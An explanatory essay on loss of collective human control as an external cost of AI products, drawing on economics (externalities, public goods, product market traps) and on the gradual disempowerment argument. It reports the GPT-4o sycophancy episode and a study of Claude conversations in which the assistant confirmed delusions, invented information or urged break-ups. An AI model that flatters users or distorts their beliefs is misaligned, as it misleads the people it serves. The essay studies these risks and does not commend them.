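# Loss of collective human control as an external cost of AI products that satisfy their buyers

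## Background: external costs, shared goods and structural misalignment

An external cost falls on people other than the one who causes it. Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) products can impose such a cost even when they work well. In this argument, each buyer gains, while people in general lose some of their ability to steer their economy, culture and state. The argument does not depend on an AI system disobeying its owner, or on fraud or accident.

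A hypothetical retailer employs eight people to compare bids, negotiate delivery dates and decide which suppliers to keep. It buys an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) and over a year lets it take over their work. Prices fall a little and orders arrive on time. Suppliers get what their contracts promise, and the eight employees receive severance pay and find other jobs. The owner is justifiably happy with the purchase.

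The case is simplified, but firms have begun to move in its direction. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) describes several companies that sell such agents to retailers. Pactum, one of them, claims on its website that Walmart has used its software to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. In Bao Yilong's (鲍奕龙) *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, Vladimir Keil, who runs the purchasing start-up Lio, says that no client trusts its agent on the first day. At first the agent proposes each move and a person approves it. As trust grows, clients let it negotiate alone over sums that rise from thousands of dollars to hundreds of thousands, although Lio keeps specialists involved in the largest contracts. Purchasing departments with nobody left in them are still rare. In a survey that the consultancy AlixPartners cites in *The Future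 Of Procurement* (2026), only about 5 per cent of organisations had fully deployed AI across purchasing, while 60 per cent were planning or piloting it.

The retailer's choice may have reduced other people's influence over how the firm behaves. The eight buyers had a modest say, because they could drop a supplier with a bad safety record, argue with a manager, talk to a journalist or go on strike. Suppliers could appeal to a person who knew them. People in the town mattered to the retailer as possible workers as well as customers, and a firm that no longer needs their work has one less reason to care what they think of it. A single retailer's choice changes little, because the eight can go to other employers who do need them. If most employers make the same choice, the eight lose that option, and nearly everyone would lose influence, including the retailer's owner, who is also a citizen and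 a neighbour.

Collective human control is the ability of people together to steer and correct the large systems they live under. Losing it differs from losing a wage, which severance pay or a new job can replace. Delegation, meaning handing an AI system a task or decision that a person would have done or made, does not necessarily cause this loss. Keil said that before agents arrived, large companies did not bother to negotiate purchases below 50,000 dollars, so an agent that does so takes over work that nobody was doing. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) adds that AI advice can widen access to expertise, improve poor decisions and help people who cannot afford a professional. Its question is therefore whether delegation is better or worse than a particular alternative, for particular people and under particular institutions.

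### The economist's terms

Economists have a vocabulary for costs of this general shape. An externality is a cost that a choice imposes on people who are not party to it and that the chooser does not pay. Alfred Marshall developed the concept in the 1890s, and Arthur Pigou brought it to wider attention in the 1920s. (A benefit can be external too, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard.)

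Suppose that a tannery discharges waste into a river where other people fish. The private marginal cost of a hide is what one more hide costs the tannery in skins, wages and chemicals, say 40 dollars. The waste from that hide also spoils fish worth 15 dollars. The social marginal cost adds the two together:

social marginal cost = private marginal cost + marginal external cost = 40 + 15 = 55 dollars.

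If the hide sells for 50 dollars, the tannery gains 10 dollars and the fishers lose 15, so together they are 5 dollars worse off. The tannery still makes the hide because it pays only its own costs of 40 dollars. This can happen even if the owner is neither greedy nor careless.

Economists usually propose one of three remedies. A Pigouvian tax charges the tannery for the harm that each additional hide does to others, here 15 dollars, so that it stops making hides worth less than their full cost. Property rights settle who may decide about the river, for instance by giving the fishers a right to clean water that they can defend in court. In Coasean bargaining, the two sides use such rights to reach a private agreement, in which the tannery might pay the fishers to accept some waste. Each remedy is easier to apply when, as on this river, somebody can measure the damage and identify who has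 suffered it.

A public good is one that people can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be excluded from using. A lighthouse serves the tenth ship as well as the first, and its keeper cannot hide the beam from captains who refuse to pay. Such goods invite free riding, which means benefiting from something while leaving others to pay for it. It is also hard to exclude people from a common-pool resource, but each use leaves less for others. Groundwater under a farming district is an example. Every pump lowers the water in neighbouring wells, and a farmer who pumps less mostly leaves more for the others to pump. Garrett Hardin and Elinor Ostrom disagreed about whether users can manage such resources without an outside authority.

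### The gradual disempowerment argument

Jan Kulveit and colleagues applied thinking of this kind to human influence in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper of January 2025. Most earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with deliberate misuse, or with AI systems that suddenly seize power. Kulveit and colleagues described a slower route on which no AI system seizes anything. Their argument consists of six claims:

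1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve people's preferences fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and through the plain fact that the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
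4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so that a loss in one aggravates the loss in the rest. A firm can turn economic power into favourable laws, for example, and favourable laws into more economic power.
6. If the drift goes far enough in several systems at once, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to the point where they cannot keep themselves alive.

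The argument depends mainly on the distinction between explicit and implicit influence. People who like coffee exercise explicit influence when they buy a cup or vote for a party that promises to lower the duty on beans. Implicit influence needs no such act, because it comes from companies and states depending on people's work. A coffee company needs growers, drivers and café staff, so it has to offer them wages and conditions they will accept, and a state that relies on taxes from their earnings has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If machines grow, ship and pour the coffee, this implicit influence disappears at once. Customers' explicit influence then weakens too, because most of them earn their money by working. Once their work has lost its value, they have less to spend, and the company does better to attend to whoever still has money, which may be other firms.

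*Position*, the version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, answers two objections. The first is that new technology has usually made people better off. The paper replies that institutions had to look after people because the institutions could not thrive without them, so the good record is weak evidence about a technology that removes that need. For instance, a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. The second objection is that people would see the trouble coming and act together to stop it. The paper's reply rests on the links between the economy and politics. People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but the firms that gain from replacing them can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion.

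People often observe that money buys political influence, but the claim that institutions serve people mainly because they need people's work is much harder to check, since no society has ever managed without human work. Traditions, constitutions and sympathy may keep institutions serving people for longer than the argument allows. People could also keep a claim on the economy by owning shares in it.

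*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several such scenarios, finds that they all assume, openly or tacitly, that AI will advance without interruption while people gradually lose influence. If progress stops at a level where firms still need many workers, people keep much of their implicit influence. The thesis is therefore best read as a conditional forecast. Kulveit and colleagues themselves write only that the process could plausibly end in human extinction or something similar.

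### Why obedient products may not be enough

AI researchers use the word "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to do what some person or institution wants. The AI researcher Andrew Critch adopted this definition in a 2020 overview of research areas and argued that success at alignment would not make humanity safe. He objected that such work usually considers one person and one AI system at a time, whereas the dangers that worried him come from the interaction of many people and many systems. *Position* likewise concludes that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough to preserve human influence.

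Suppose the retailer's agent orders ten thousand umbrellas when the shop needed one thousand. This is a visible fault, one that the buyer notices and can punish by complaining or changing vendors, so vendors have a strong incentive to fix it. Now suppose that the agent never errs and that the suppliers use equally good agents to sell. The agents settle prices, quantities and delivery dates in seconds. Every firm gets what it asked for, but people have fewer and fewer chances to object to how the trade as a whole is developing. If the economy comes to serve people less as a result, that is structural misalignment, a state in which AI products satisfy their individual users while the economy, culture or state they make up serves people less. Customer satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of how well the whole system serves people. The retailer has nothing to complain about, and a rival vendor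 cannot win its business by offering a fix, because one changed purchase would leave the general condition almost exactly as it was.

Having a person sign off on the agent's deals does not necessarily restore control. *The social consequences of AI delegation* points out that the human role can shrink to quickly endorsing whatever the machine proposes. Control depends on whether that person has the time, information and incentive to contest the proposal. The same paper gives a cultural example of a loss that no single user would notice. If a few developers nudge the values of a whole population through the advice their products give, they influence collective outcomes in a way that no established framework governs.

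Critch expected market incentives to correct visible faults and leave the rest. He scored how neglected research areas were, out of ten. Preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, fell from 5 in 2015 to 1 in 2020, and he predicted 0 for 2030 because companies need it to make products that sell. Work on limiting harmful side effects scored 6, 5 and 4 for the same years. His legal explanation for the difference was that courts deal more easily with harms that have one responsible party than with harms that many parties produce together. He calls the scores entirely subjective, and they predate the spread of chatbots, but the commercial incentive he describes does not depend on them.

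The general idea predates the current generation of AI products. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to classing every danger as either accident or misuse. They pointed to the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. Historians still dispute whether the railways helped cause the First World War, but if they did, they did so while running as their builders intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called such risks structural, and said AI might produce them by displacing labour and encouraging monopolies, among other ways. They test for structural risk by asking whether much would change if one person behaved differently. If not, better engineers and more scrupulous users will not remove the danger. Later work has formalised this idea. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), for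 example, presents a model in which delegation continues to benefit each person while the collective result gets worse.

### How much firms and consumers delegate

AI use is now common, but thorough delegation is much less so. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) summarises a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper based on a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average 69 per cent of the firms used some form of AI, yet more than 90 per cent reported no effect on employment over the previous three years.

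A Goldman Sachs survey of August 2026 shows the same gap among small American businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of respondents used AI, up from 56 per cent in 2024, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Of the users, 93 per cent reported a positive effect on their business. All 2,473 respondents had been through the bank's own training programme, so they may be keener on AI than most. The wording of the question also matters. The United States Census Bureau asked firms more narrowly whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks, and Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* put the figure in late 2025 at 11 per cent, weighted by employment.

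Small firms also report that their customers delegate work to AI. In the survey behind PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, firms that used AI frequently estimated that they lost 7 per cent of revenue because customers used AI instead, and that they saved the equivalent of 16 per cent by using AI in place of outside help. These figures are the owners' guesses. However, 23 per cent of the businesses said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work.

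## What customer satisfaction shows and what it leaves out

Nearly all the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey said AI had helped their business. Such answers are good evidence that a product does what its buyer wanted. But a satisfied buyer may have missed a fault in the product, a cost they will bear later, or a cost that falls on someone else.

The retailer with the purchasing agent could miss all three. An unnoticed fault might be a clause that the agent accepts in every contract, letting suppliers raise prices after two years. Nobody at the firm complains because nobody there has read the contracts. An internality is a harm that people do to their future selves by giving the future too little weight when they choose. Smoking is the standard example. The retailer's owner might know that a firm without experienced buyers will depend entirely on its software vendor, but put off thinking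 about it because the savings arrive this month. The externality is the loss of influence among former staff, suppliers and townspeople, which never appears in the firm's accounts.

### Which of these harms competition corrects

Competition between sellers corrects faults that buyers can see, such as the surplus umbrellas, so an unnoticed fault tends to last only until someone exposes it. A rival vendor has a strong incentive to tell the retailer about the price clause, and an auditor or trade journalist might expose it first. Correction takes longer where buyers cannot judge quality even after the purchase, as with much medical or legal advice.

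Competition is less reliable at correcting internalities. Some customers know their own weaknesses and pay for protection, such as an app that locks them out of other apps. But most sales go to the company that pleases the customer at the moment of choice. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report in *Digital addiction* (2026) that many people spend more time on social media than they would prefer. They estimate that addiction drives about a third of all use, according to the Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026). The problem has persisted even though people can choose among several rival platforms.

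Competition may make externalities worse. Suppose one vendor's agent always lets suppliers appeal to a human buyer, and this feature costs each retailer $2,000 a year. Retailers would be paying for a feature that benefits their suppliers, so a vendor that leaves it out will win customers. There are exceptions, since some shoppers pay extra for fair-trade coffee and a company may avoid harming outsiders to protect its reputation. But both depend on people knowing about the harm and caring enough to act on it.

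### An over-flattering chatbot

Two episodes at OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, show how pressure from customers works. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Users soon noticed that it flattered them absurdly and posted examples in public, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

In an account published that May, OpenAI said it had begun to use customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and concluded that this had probably weakened the safeguards against flattery. Before the release, the small group of users who tried the new version had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. Customer approval thus helped to create a fault that OpenAI later removed because customers complained. They complained because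 the flattery was obvious enough to recognise, and a version that flattered them half as much might have stayed in service.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, long after it had rolled back the April update to that model. Many users protested. Some had built working habits around the older model and others had grown attached to its warmth. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. This protest is harder to interpret than the complaints in April. The users may have judged their own interests correctly, or some may have relied on the model in a way they would later regret. Competition favors restoring the model in either case, because the subscription fee is the same. Both times, users complained about how the model affected them, so OpenAI's responses give little evidence of how it would treat a harm to people who never use ChatGPT.

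### Approval and disempowerment in conversations with Claude

One bad update is weak evidence about what users approve of in general. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger body of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that do not reflect their own values, or act against those values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, press a view about economic needs that the person does not really share, or draft a public comment that misstates what the person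 thinks.

A transcript seldom reveals a user's real values, so the study mostly measured the potential for such harm, in three categories:

- Reality distortion potential, as when the assistant confirms a delusion or invents information.
- Value judgement distortion potential, as when a user lets the assistant decide who is a good person.
- Action distortion potential, as when a user hands over personal decisions or sends the assistant's messages word for word.

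Claude models read the conversations, which protected users' privacy. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. In a check against human graders, more than 95 per cent of the larger model's grades were within one level of the human grade, though this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 per cent of them, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases in the other two categories were rarer, but each category had more than one per 10,000 conversations. The rates varied widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health,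 and under 1 per cent of those about software.

Some conversations also showed signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent a user had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and regretted it immediately. These rates are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong.

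To measure customer satisfaction, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Ratings were also above the baseline where users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below it where they had apparently acted, or made a value judgement, against their own values. The study used regret as one sign of cases of the second kind, so their low ratings partly reflect how it identified them. Even so, the contrast is what one would expect if customers penalise only the faults they notice. For example, a man who has come to believe that his colleagues are spying on him has no reason to give a low rating to the assistant that agreed with him.

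The comparison does not prove that people prefer harmful answers. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. Someone who asks for a complete script may approve simply because the script saved an hour. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and Claude's users may differ from those of other assistants. The study also examined each conversation in isolation, so it has no data on what people did afterward.

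A thumbs-up also does not change the product directly. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a preference model, a program that scores answers by how much people would like them. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts that they had designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change the share of disempowering ones. On this evidence, the training did not worsen the problem, as raw ratings might have, but it did not correct it either.

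Some of the harm falls on people outside the conversation. The most common subject of reality distortion potential was what a third party thought or felt, and in some conversations Claude called a user's partner toxic or narcissistic and recommended a break-up. The partner cannot rate that advice. The study does not measure collective human control, because it defines people as empowered if they see the world accurately and act on their own values, even when the world around them ignores those values. Sharma and colleagues do suggest a link to collective control, which their data cannot test: if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams defer too much, important work may come to reflect human values less.

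### What people would want for giving up AI

Economists often measure satisfaction in money. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated this surplus for American users of tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They surveyed 1,491 users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each was asked whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for one amount, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500.

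From the answers the researchers fitted a curve that gives the probability of accepting an offer of *p* dollars:

probability of accepting = Λ(α + β ln *p*).

Here Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the survey answers determine α and β. The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept. To get the mean, the researchers added up the share who would refuse across every amount from 0 to 500 dollars. It rose from 98 dollars a month in 2025 to 124.50 in 2026. The national total then follows by multiplication:

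124.50 dollars × 115.33 million users × 12 months = about 172 billion dollars a year.

The figure for 2025 was 116 billion dollars. Consumers worldwide spent only about 14 billion on these tools that year, so most of the value went to users.

A minority of enthusiasts accounts for much of that total. In March 2026 half of the users said they would give up AI for about 11 dollars a month, while 12 per cent turned down even 500. (The paper gives the 2025 median as 3.39 dollars in one place and 2.27 in another.) The estimate may be too high, because the offers were hypothetical and people who answer online surveys may like software more than most. The cap at 500 dollars, however, lowers it. Even so, the benefit looks large, and anyone who wants to restrain delegation has to weigh the loss of that benefit.

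Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they did not attempt a full welfare analysis. They left out externalities, and mention digital addiction and the loss of expertise as possible examples. The survey question also has a less obvious omission, since each respondent imagines giving up AI while colleagues, classmates and competitors keep it.

Researchers sensibly hold everyone else's use fixed in this way, because it matches the choice buyers face and respondents can picture it easily. For many products it also makes no difference. A toaster, for example, is worth the same to its owner whatever the neighbours own. But suppose ten people apply for one job, and each would want 50 dollars to give up an AI tool that polishes application letters, because the only clumsy letter would be rejected immediately. Adding up their answers gives a surplus of 500 dollars. Yet one of the ten would get the job even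 if nobody used the tool, so they might lose very little if they all gave it up together.

### Users who would rather nobody had the product

A method for measuring this difference comes from Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, an article in the *American Economic Review*. The 2024 draft by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues sets out the algebra. Write *u*(1, *X*) for how well off a person is when using the product while a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) for how well off the same person is without it. Life in a world where nobody has the product, *u*(0, 0), counts as zero. At a price *p*, two measures are possible for somebody who uses it:

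individual surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *p* − *u*(0, *X*)

product market surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *p* − *u*(0, 0) = *u*(1, *X*) − *p*

Surveys normally estimate the individual surplus, which compares using a product with going without it while others use it. The product market surplus compares using the product with a world where it does not exist. For example, a free app might leave a user 10 dollars worse off than if it did not exist, while being the only person without it would leave the same user 60 dollars worse off. The individual surplus is then −10 − (−60) = 50 dollars, and the product market surplus is −10 dollars. This user would demand 50 dollars to quit alone but would pay 10 dollars to make the app disappear for everyone.

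Bursztyn and colleagues use the term "product market trap" for a situation in which people choose to use a product although they would prefer that it did not exist. This can happen even to people with perfect foresight and self-control, so it differs from addiction. The usual measure, the sum of individual users' surpluses, overstates the benefit of a product in such a trap, but it can understate the benefit of other products. If doctors who use AI make fewer mistakes, their patients gain without using it themselves, and the sum leaves out that gain.

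To test whether social media is such a trap, the researchers ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked each student how much money they would want to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A computer would then draw a sum at random, and a selected student would receive it only if it was at least as much as they had asked for, so nobody gained by exaggerating. The students next considered a mass deactivation, which the researchers promised to carry out if they could recruit more than two thirds of the students at a university. The table gives the average answers from the published version, as *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) repeats them.

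| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | wants 55 dollars | wants 47 dollars |
| The student, after the other participants have also had an offer to leave | wants 39 dollars | wants 37 dollars |
| All participants together (answers of users) | would pay 24 dollars | would pay 6 dollars |
| All participants together (answers of users and non-users) | would pay 43 dollars | would pay 9 dollars |

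Both platforms make their users considerably better off by the usual measure, but the collective measure shows that 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. Users who wished the platform did not exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out (40 per cent for TikTok and 76 per cent for Instagram). The researchers repeated the procedure with navigation apps to check that students were not just confused by it or hostile to technology companies. Students valued those apps highly even under collective exit, and only 5 per cent wanted a world without them.

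The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused seem to like the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39 per cent of those who refused said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57 per cent of those willing to take part. The two ways of asking also gave different results for TikTok, where only 33 per cent of users said outright that they would prefer a world without it. Oddly, students wanted 39 dollars to leave TikTok after most others had probably gone, but would pay 24 dollars for everyone to go. The 2024 draft suggests, as an explanation, that some people enjoy having what others lack.

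### Parents and the AI rat race

Some of the same researchers looked for a similar pattern in the demand for AI. For *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked parents of teenagers, 1,992 of them in the two main experiments, how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child's education. The subscription's market price was 60 dollars. Each parent answered for four scenarios, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in the state used AI.

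In the first experiment, with 993 American parents, willingness to pay rose by 1.83 dollars for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers who used AI. Parents were willing to pay over 60 per cent more when that share was 80 per cent than when it was 20 per cent. All the parents had read that AI improves writing and language work while students use it. About half also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI for a semester scored nearly 20 per cent lower in quantitative reasoning once they had to work without it. Parents who read this warning came to expect AI to harm cognitive skills, while the others still expected a benefit, but the two groups were willing to pay almost the same amount.

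The warning did change what parents wanted for students in general. The researchers asked parents whether they would prefer that no student could use AI tools and that all learned as they had before. The warning raised the share who said yes from 44 to 57 per cent. This result is relevant to whether schools should impose common restrictions, but it also shows that a sale may reveal little about the buyer's wider preferences.

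Bursztyn and colleagues describe the parents' position as a rat race, in which people pay for an advantage that they would prefer nobody to have. Suppose that classmates' use of AI puts a child without it at a disadvantage worth 50 dollars to the parent. Buying AI brings short-run gains worth 100 dollars, but it costs 20 dollars and does 60 dollars' worth of damage to the child's later skills. The parent then compares three outcomes:

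- Nobody uses AI: 0 dollars.
- The classmates use it and the child does not: −50 dollars.
- The classmates use it and so does the child: −50 + 100 − 20 − 60 = −30 dollars.

The parent buys because −30 is better than −50, though both are worse than 0. This structure resembles a prisoner's dilemma, which a later section explains. If a warning raises the expected damage from 60 to 75 dollars, buying yields −45 and is still the better choice, but the parent has more reason to wish that nobody used AI.

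In this simple example, however, the parent should at least be willing to pay less after the warning. The paper's model assumes that a child's skills are worth more when classmates are skilled too, so the loss matters less if everyone learns less, and willingness to pay can stay the same. But in the second experiment, which had 999 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada and left out the message about short-run benefits, the warning cut willingness to pay by about 4.20 dollars, close to a fifth. Warnings can therefore reduce demand somewhat, at least when nobody reminds parents of those benefits.

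An experiment counts against another explanation for the influence of other teenagers, that parents take wide use as a sign of quality. The researchers told some parents that about 40 per cent of teenagers in their state used AI and others that about 80 per cent did. The two groups rated the quality of an AI product about the same and were about equally likely to want a ban. The parents' own words are weaker evidence for social pressure. The researchers asked 458 parents why they let their child use AI although they would prefer that no student did. Fear of disadvantage was the most common reason, but only about 20 per cent gave it, and others said that they allowed only limited use or did not control what the child did. The sample is also selective, since half of the recruits were excluded for failing a question about how the payment worked.

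These experiments measure competition for relative position. When one teenager moves up the class ranking another moves down, and a student who quits Instagram while friends stay loses touch with them. But people can lose collective human control without trying to keep up with anyone. The retailer bought its agent because the agent was cheaper, and would have done so even if no other shop had one. Parents and students could also readily say what troubled them when asked, whereas few buyers of purchasing software will think of the influence that townspeople have over a firm. The experiments do give reason to doubt that a product's sales, or its users' approval, show that people are better off in a world where everyone uses it. Researchers who wanted to ask the same question about collective control would first have to explain to people what they would be getting back.

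## What collective human control is and what kind of good it is

Collective control is an ability, and people can have an ability without using it, so a definition has to describe what people could do rather than what they are doing now. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, do not count, and neither do goals achieved by luck, such as winning a lottery.

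For a whole population, this idea leads to the following working definition:

*People hold collective control over a system to the extent that, if enough of them came to want a feasible change in how it works, they could bring that change about, at a cost they could bear and without the consent of anyone they cannot replace.*

"Enough of them" may mean a majority of voters, or the part of a workforce that can make a strike effective. The condition about consent rules out changes granted as favours. The subjects of a generous king may get every reform they ask for, but they depend on his mood. The words "to the extent" make control a matter of degree, so people have more of it when they can make more kinds of change, or make them faster or with less effort or expense.

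### Whether there is any control to lose

Some critics doubt that people have any collective control. Nobody planned the industrial revolution, and governments often fail to get what they want from the economies they are supposed to run. Watson and Brezovec, whose 2025 work Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it.

Control does not require command, however. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a shepherd with a dog has meaningful control of the flock without directing each sheep. Watson and Brezovec themselves recommend observing how a system works and changing the conditions around it, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by control. This kind of control is possible even on a global scale. Nobody was in charge of humanity when scientists noticed that the ozone layer was thinning and governments agreed to ban the chemicals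 responsible, yet the layer is gradually recovering.

A more careful critic could accept this and reply that people have too little control for its loss to matter much. Climate change supports this view, since governments have known about the danger for decades and have still not stopped the warming. Any loss should indeed be measured against the patchy control people have now, not an ideal. But much of that control consists of stopping things, as when voters dismiss a government or a regulator withdraws a drug. People can do this without directing the course of history, and most would notice if they no longer could. Because control is limited now, AI could also increase it, for example by detecting problems earlier or helping very large groups deliberate.

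### Three test cases

A finance ministry could set taxes on the advice of an AI system and no longer employ anyone able to draft a budget without it, even though parliament still voted on every budget. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative scenario set around 2049, describes a similar state, in which elections continue and representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that formal authority could outlast effective influence.

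A government can depend on an AI system without losing control to it, just as ministries depend on statisticians who do not run the country. How much control it keeps depends on what it can do when voters elect a party that rejects the system's advice. If the ministry can get a different budget from a rival system, and has staff who can tell a good plan from a bad one, the government keeps most of its control. It has lost nearly all of it if the only choice is to accept the recommended budget or go without one. Rival systems also help less when they make the same mistakes. Chin and colleagues warn that broadly similar models share blind spots, and they cite an estimate that three companies handled 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025.

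In the second case, machines do nearly all the work and the state pays everyone a generous income. People may have more freedom in their private lives than any earlier generation, but they have collective control only if they could change the payments, or the rules of the economy, even when the people who run the state and own the machines object. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a country to a rentier state, which lives on oil revenue instead of its citizens' labour and so has less reason to look after them. Norway is a counterexample, although it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. A population living on state payments could therefore keep control through elections and courts, but it could no longer back up its demands with a strike.

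In the third case, a few hundred people own AI systems that obey them perfectly and run both the economy and the state. Everyone else has lost control. It would be true but misleading to say that humans control this society. Chin and colleagues point out that a claim about control has to specify who has it and at what level.

### The total and the shares

The third case shows why the total amount of control humans hold differs from how they share it. The few hundred owners may be able to change society more quickly and thoroughly than any electorate today, so humans could hold more control in total than they do now but share it extremely unequally. In the finance ministry, by contrast, ministers and voters could be equally unable to change the budget, in which case they would share control equally but have almost none.

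Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine both aspects in one number, which they want AI systems to increase. They measure a person's power by roughly how many different goals that person could attain. If person 1 can be sure of attaining any one of *k*₁ goals, person 2 any one of *k*₂ goals, and so on, the simplest version of their formula for the power of the whole group is:

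*P* = −log₂(1/*k*₁ + 1/*k*₂ + …)

Suppose two people can each attain 8 goals. Then *P* = −log₂(1/8 + 1/8) = 2. If one becomes able to attain 1,024 goals while the other can attain only 2, *P* falls to −log₂(1/1,024 + 1/2), or about 1, even though the total number of attainable goals has risen from 16 to 1,026. As long as the weaker person can attain only 2 goals, *P* cannot rise above 1, however many the stronger person can attain.

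This strong aversion to inequality suits a formula meant to prevent disempowerment. But a single number doesn't show whether the total or the distribution has changed. The formula also measures what each person could attain while everyone else pursues their own goals, so it barely reflects what people can only do together. Suppose a million voters decide on a law by majority in one country, while an official tosses a coin in another. If the other voters are equally likely to want either result, one voter gets her way about half the time in both countries, so the countries score almost the same even though only the first has collective control over its laws.

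### What kind of good control is

A positional good is one whose value depends on having more of it than other people, such as a place near the front of a queue. Influence over a single decision is largely positional. Adding five members to a committee of five halves each original member's share of the votes. A firm whose AI writes better submissions to a regulator gains influence over the ruling that its rivals lose, but only until they buy the same tool. Producing more of a positional good therefore does not help. The usual remedies are to fix the shares, as equal votes do, or to limit the contest, as caps on campaign spending do.

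The ability to correct institutions is closer to a public good. Voters who can remove a corrupt government also protect neighbours who didn't vote, and protecting them leaves no less protection for anyone else. People can also lose this ability without anyone gaining it. Chin and colleagues note that control is not always zero-sum, because several groups can lose it at once. The main difficulty with such a good is free riding. Scrutinising a budget, or keeping staff who could write one without AI, takes time and money, but everyone benefits. Countries usually pay for such goods out of taxes or make the work compulsory, as with jury service.

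However, collective control does not fully fit the definition of a public good, because people can be excluded from it. For most of history, states have excluded people by denying them the vote. Those people lived under institutions corrected by others, who mostly served their own interests. Collective control is therefore a public good only among those who have a say, and a country has to keep it open to everyone by law. More of it is not always better, either, because a majority that can change any institution can also abolish a minority's rights. This is why constitutions make some changes difficult.

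The ability also depends on things that resemble a common-pool resource, such as the supply of people who know how to do the work. Klarna, a payments company, reported in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. It cut staff, but service got worse in unusual cases, and by 2025 it was hiring people again. Chin and colleagues use the episode as a warning against replacing staff too quickly. It ended fairly well, presumably because other employers had kept training and employing such people. If every company had cut its staff in the same way, Klarna would have found few people to hire. The usual remedies are limits on use and duties to replenish the supply, such as a training levy or a minimum number of qualified staff.

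Overfishing is an imperfect comparison, though, because a fisher who takes too many fish keeps them. When the retailer replaced its eight buyers, it saved their wages but did not acquire the influence that the townspeople lost, so that part of the loss is more like pollution.

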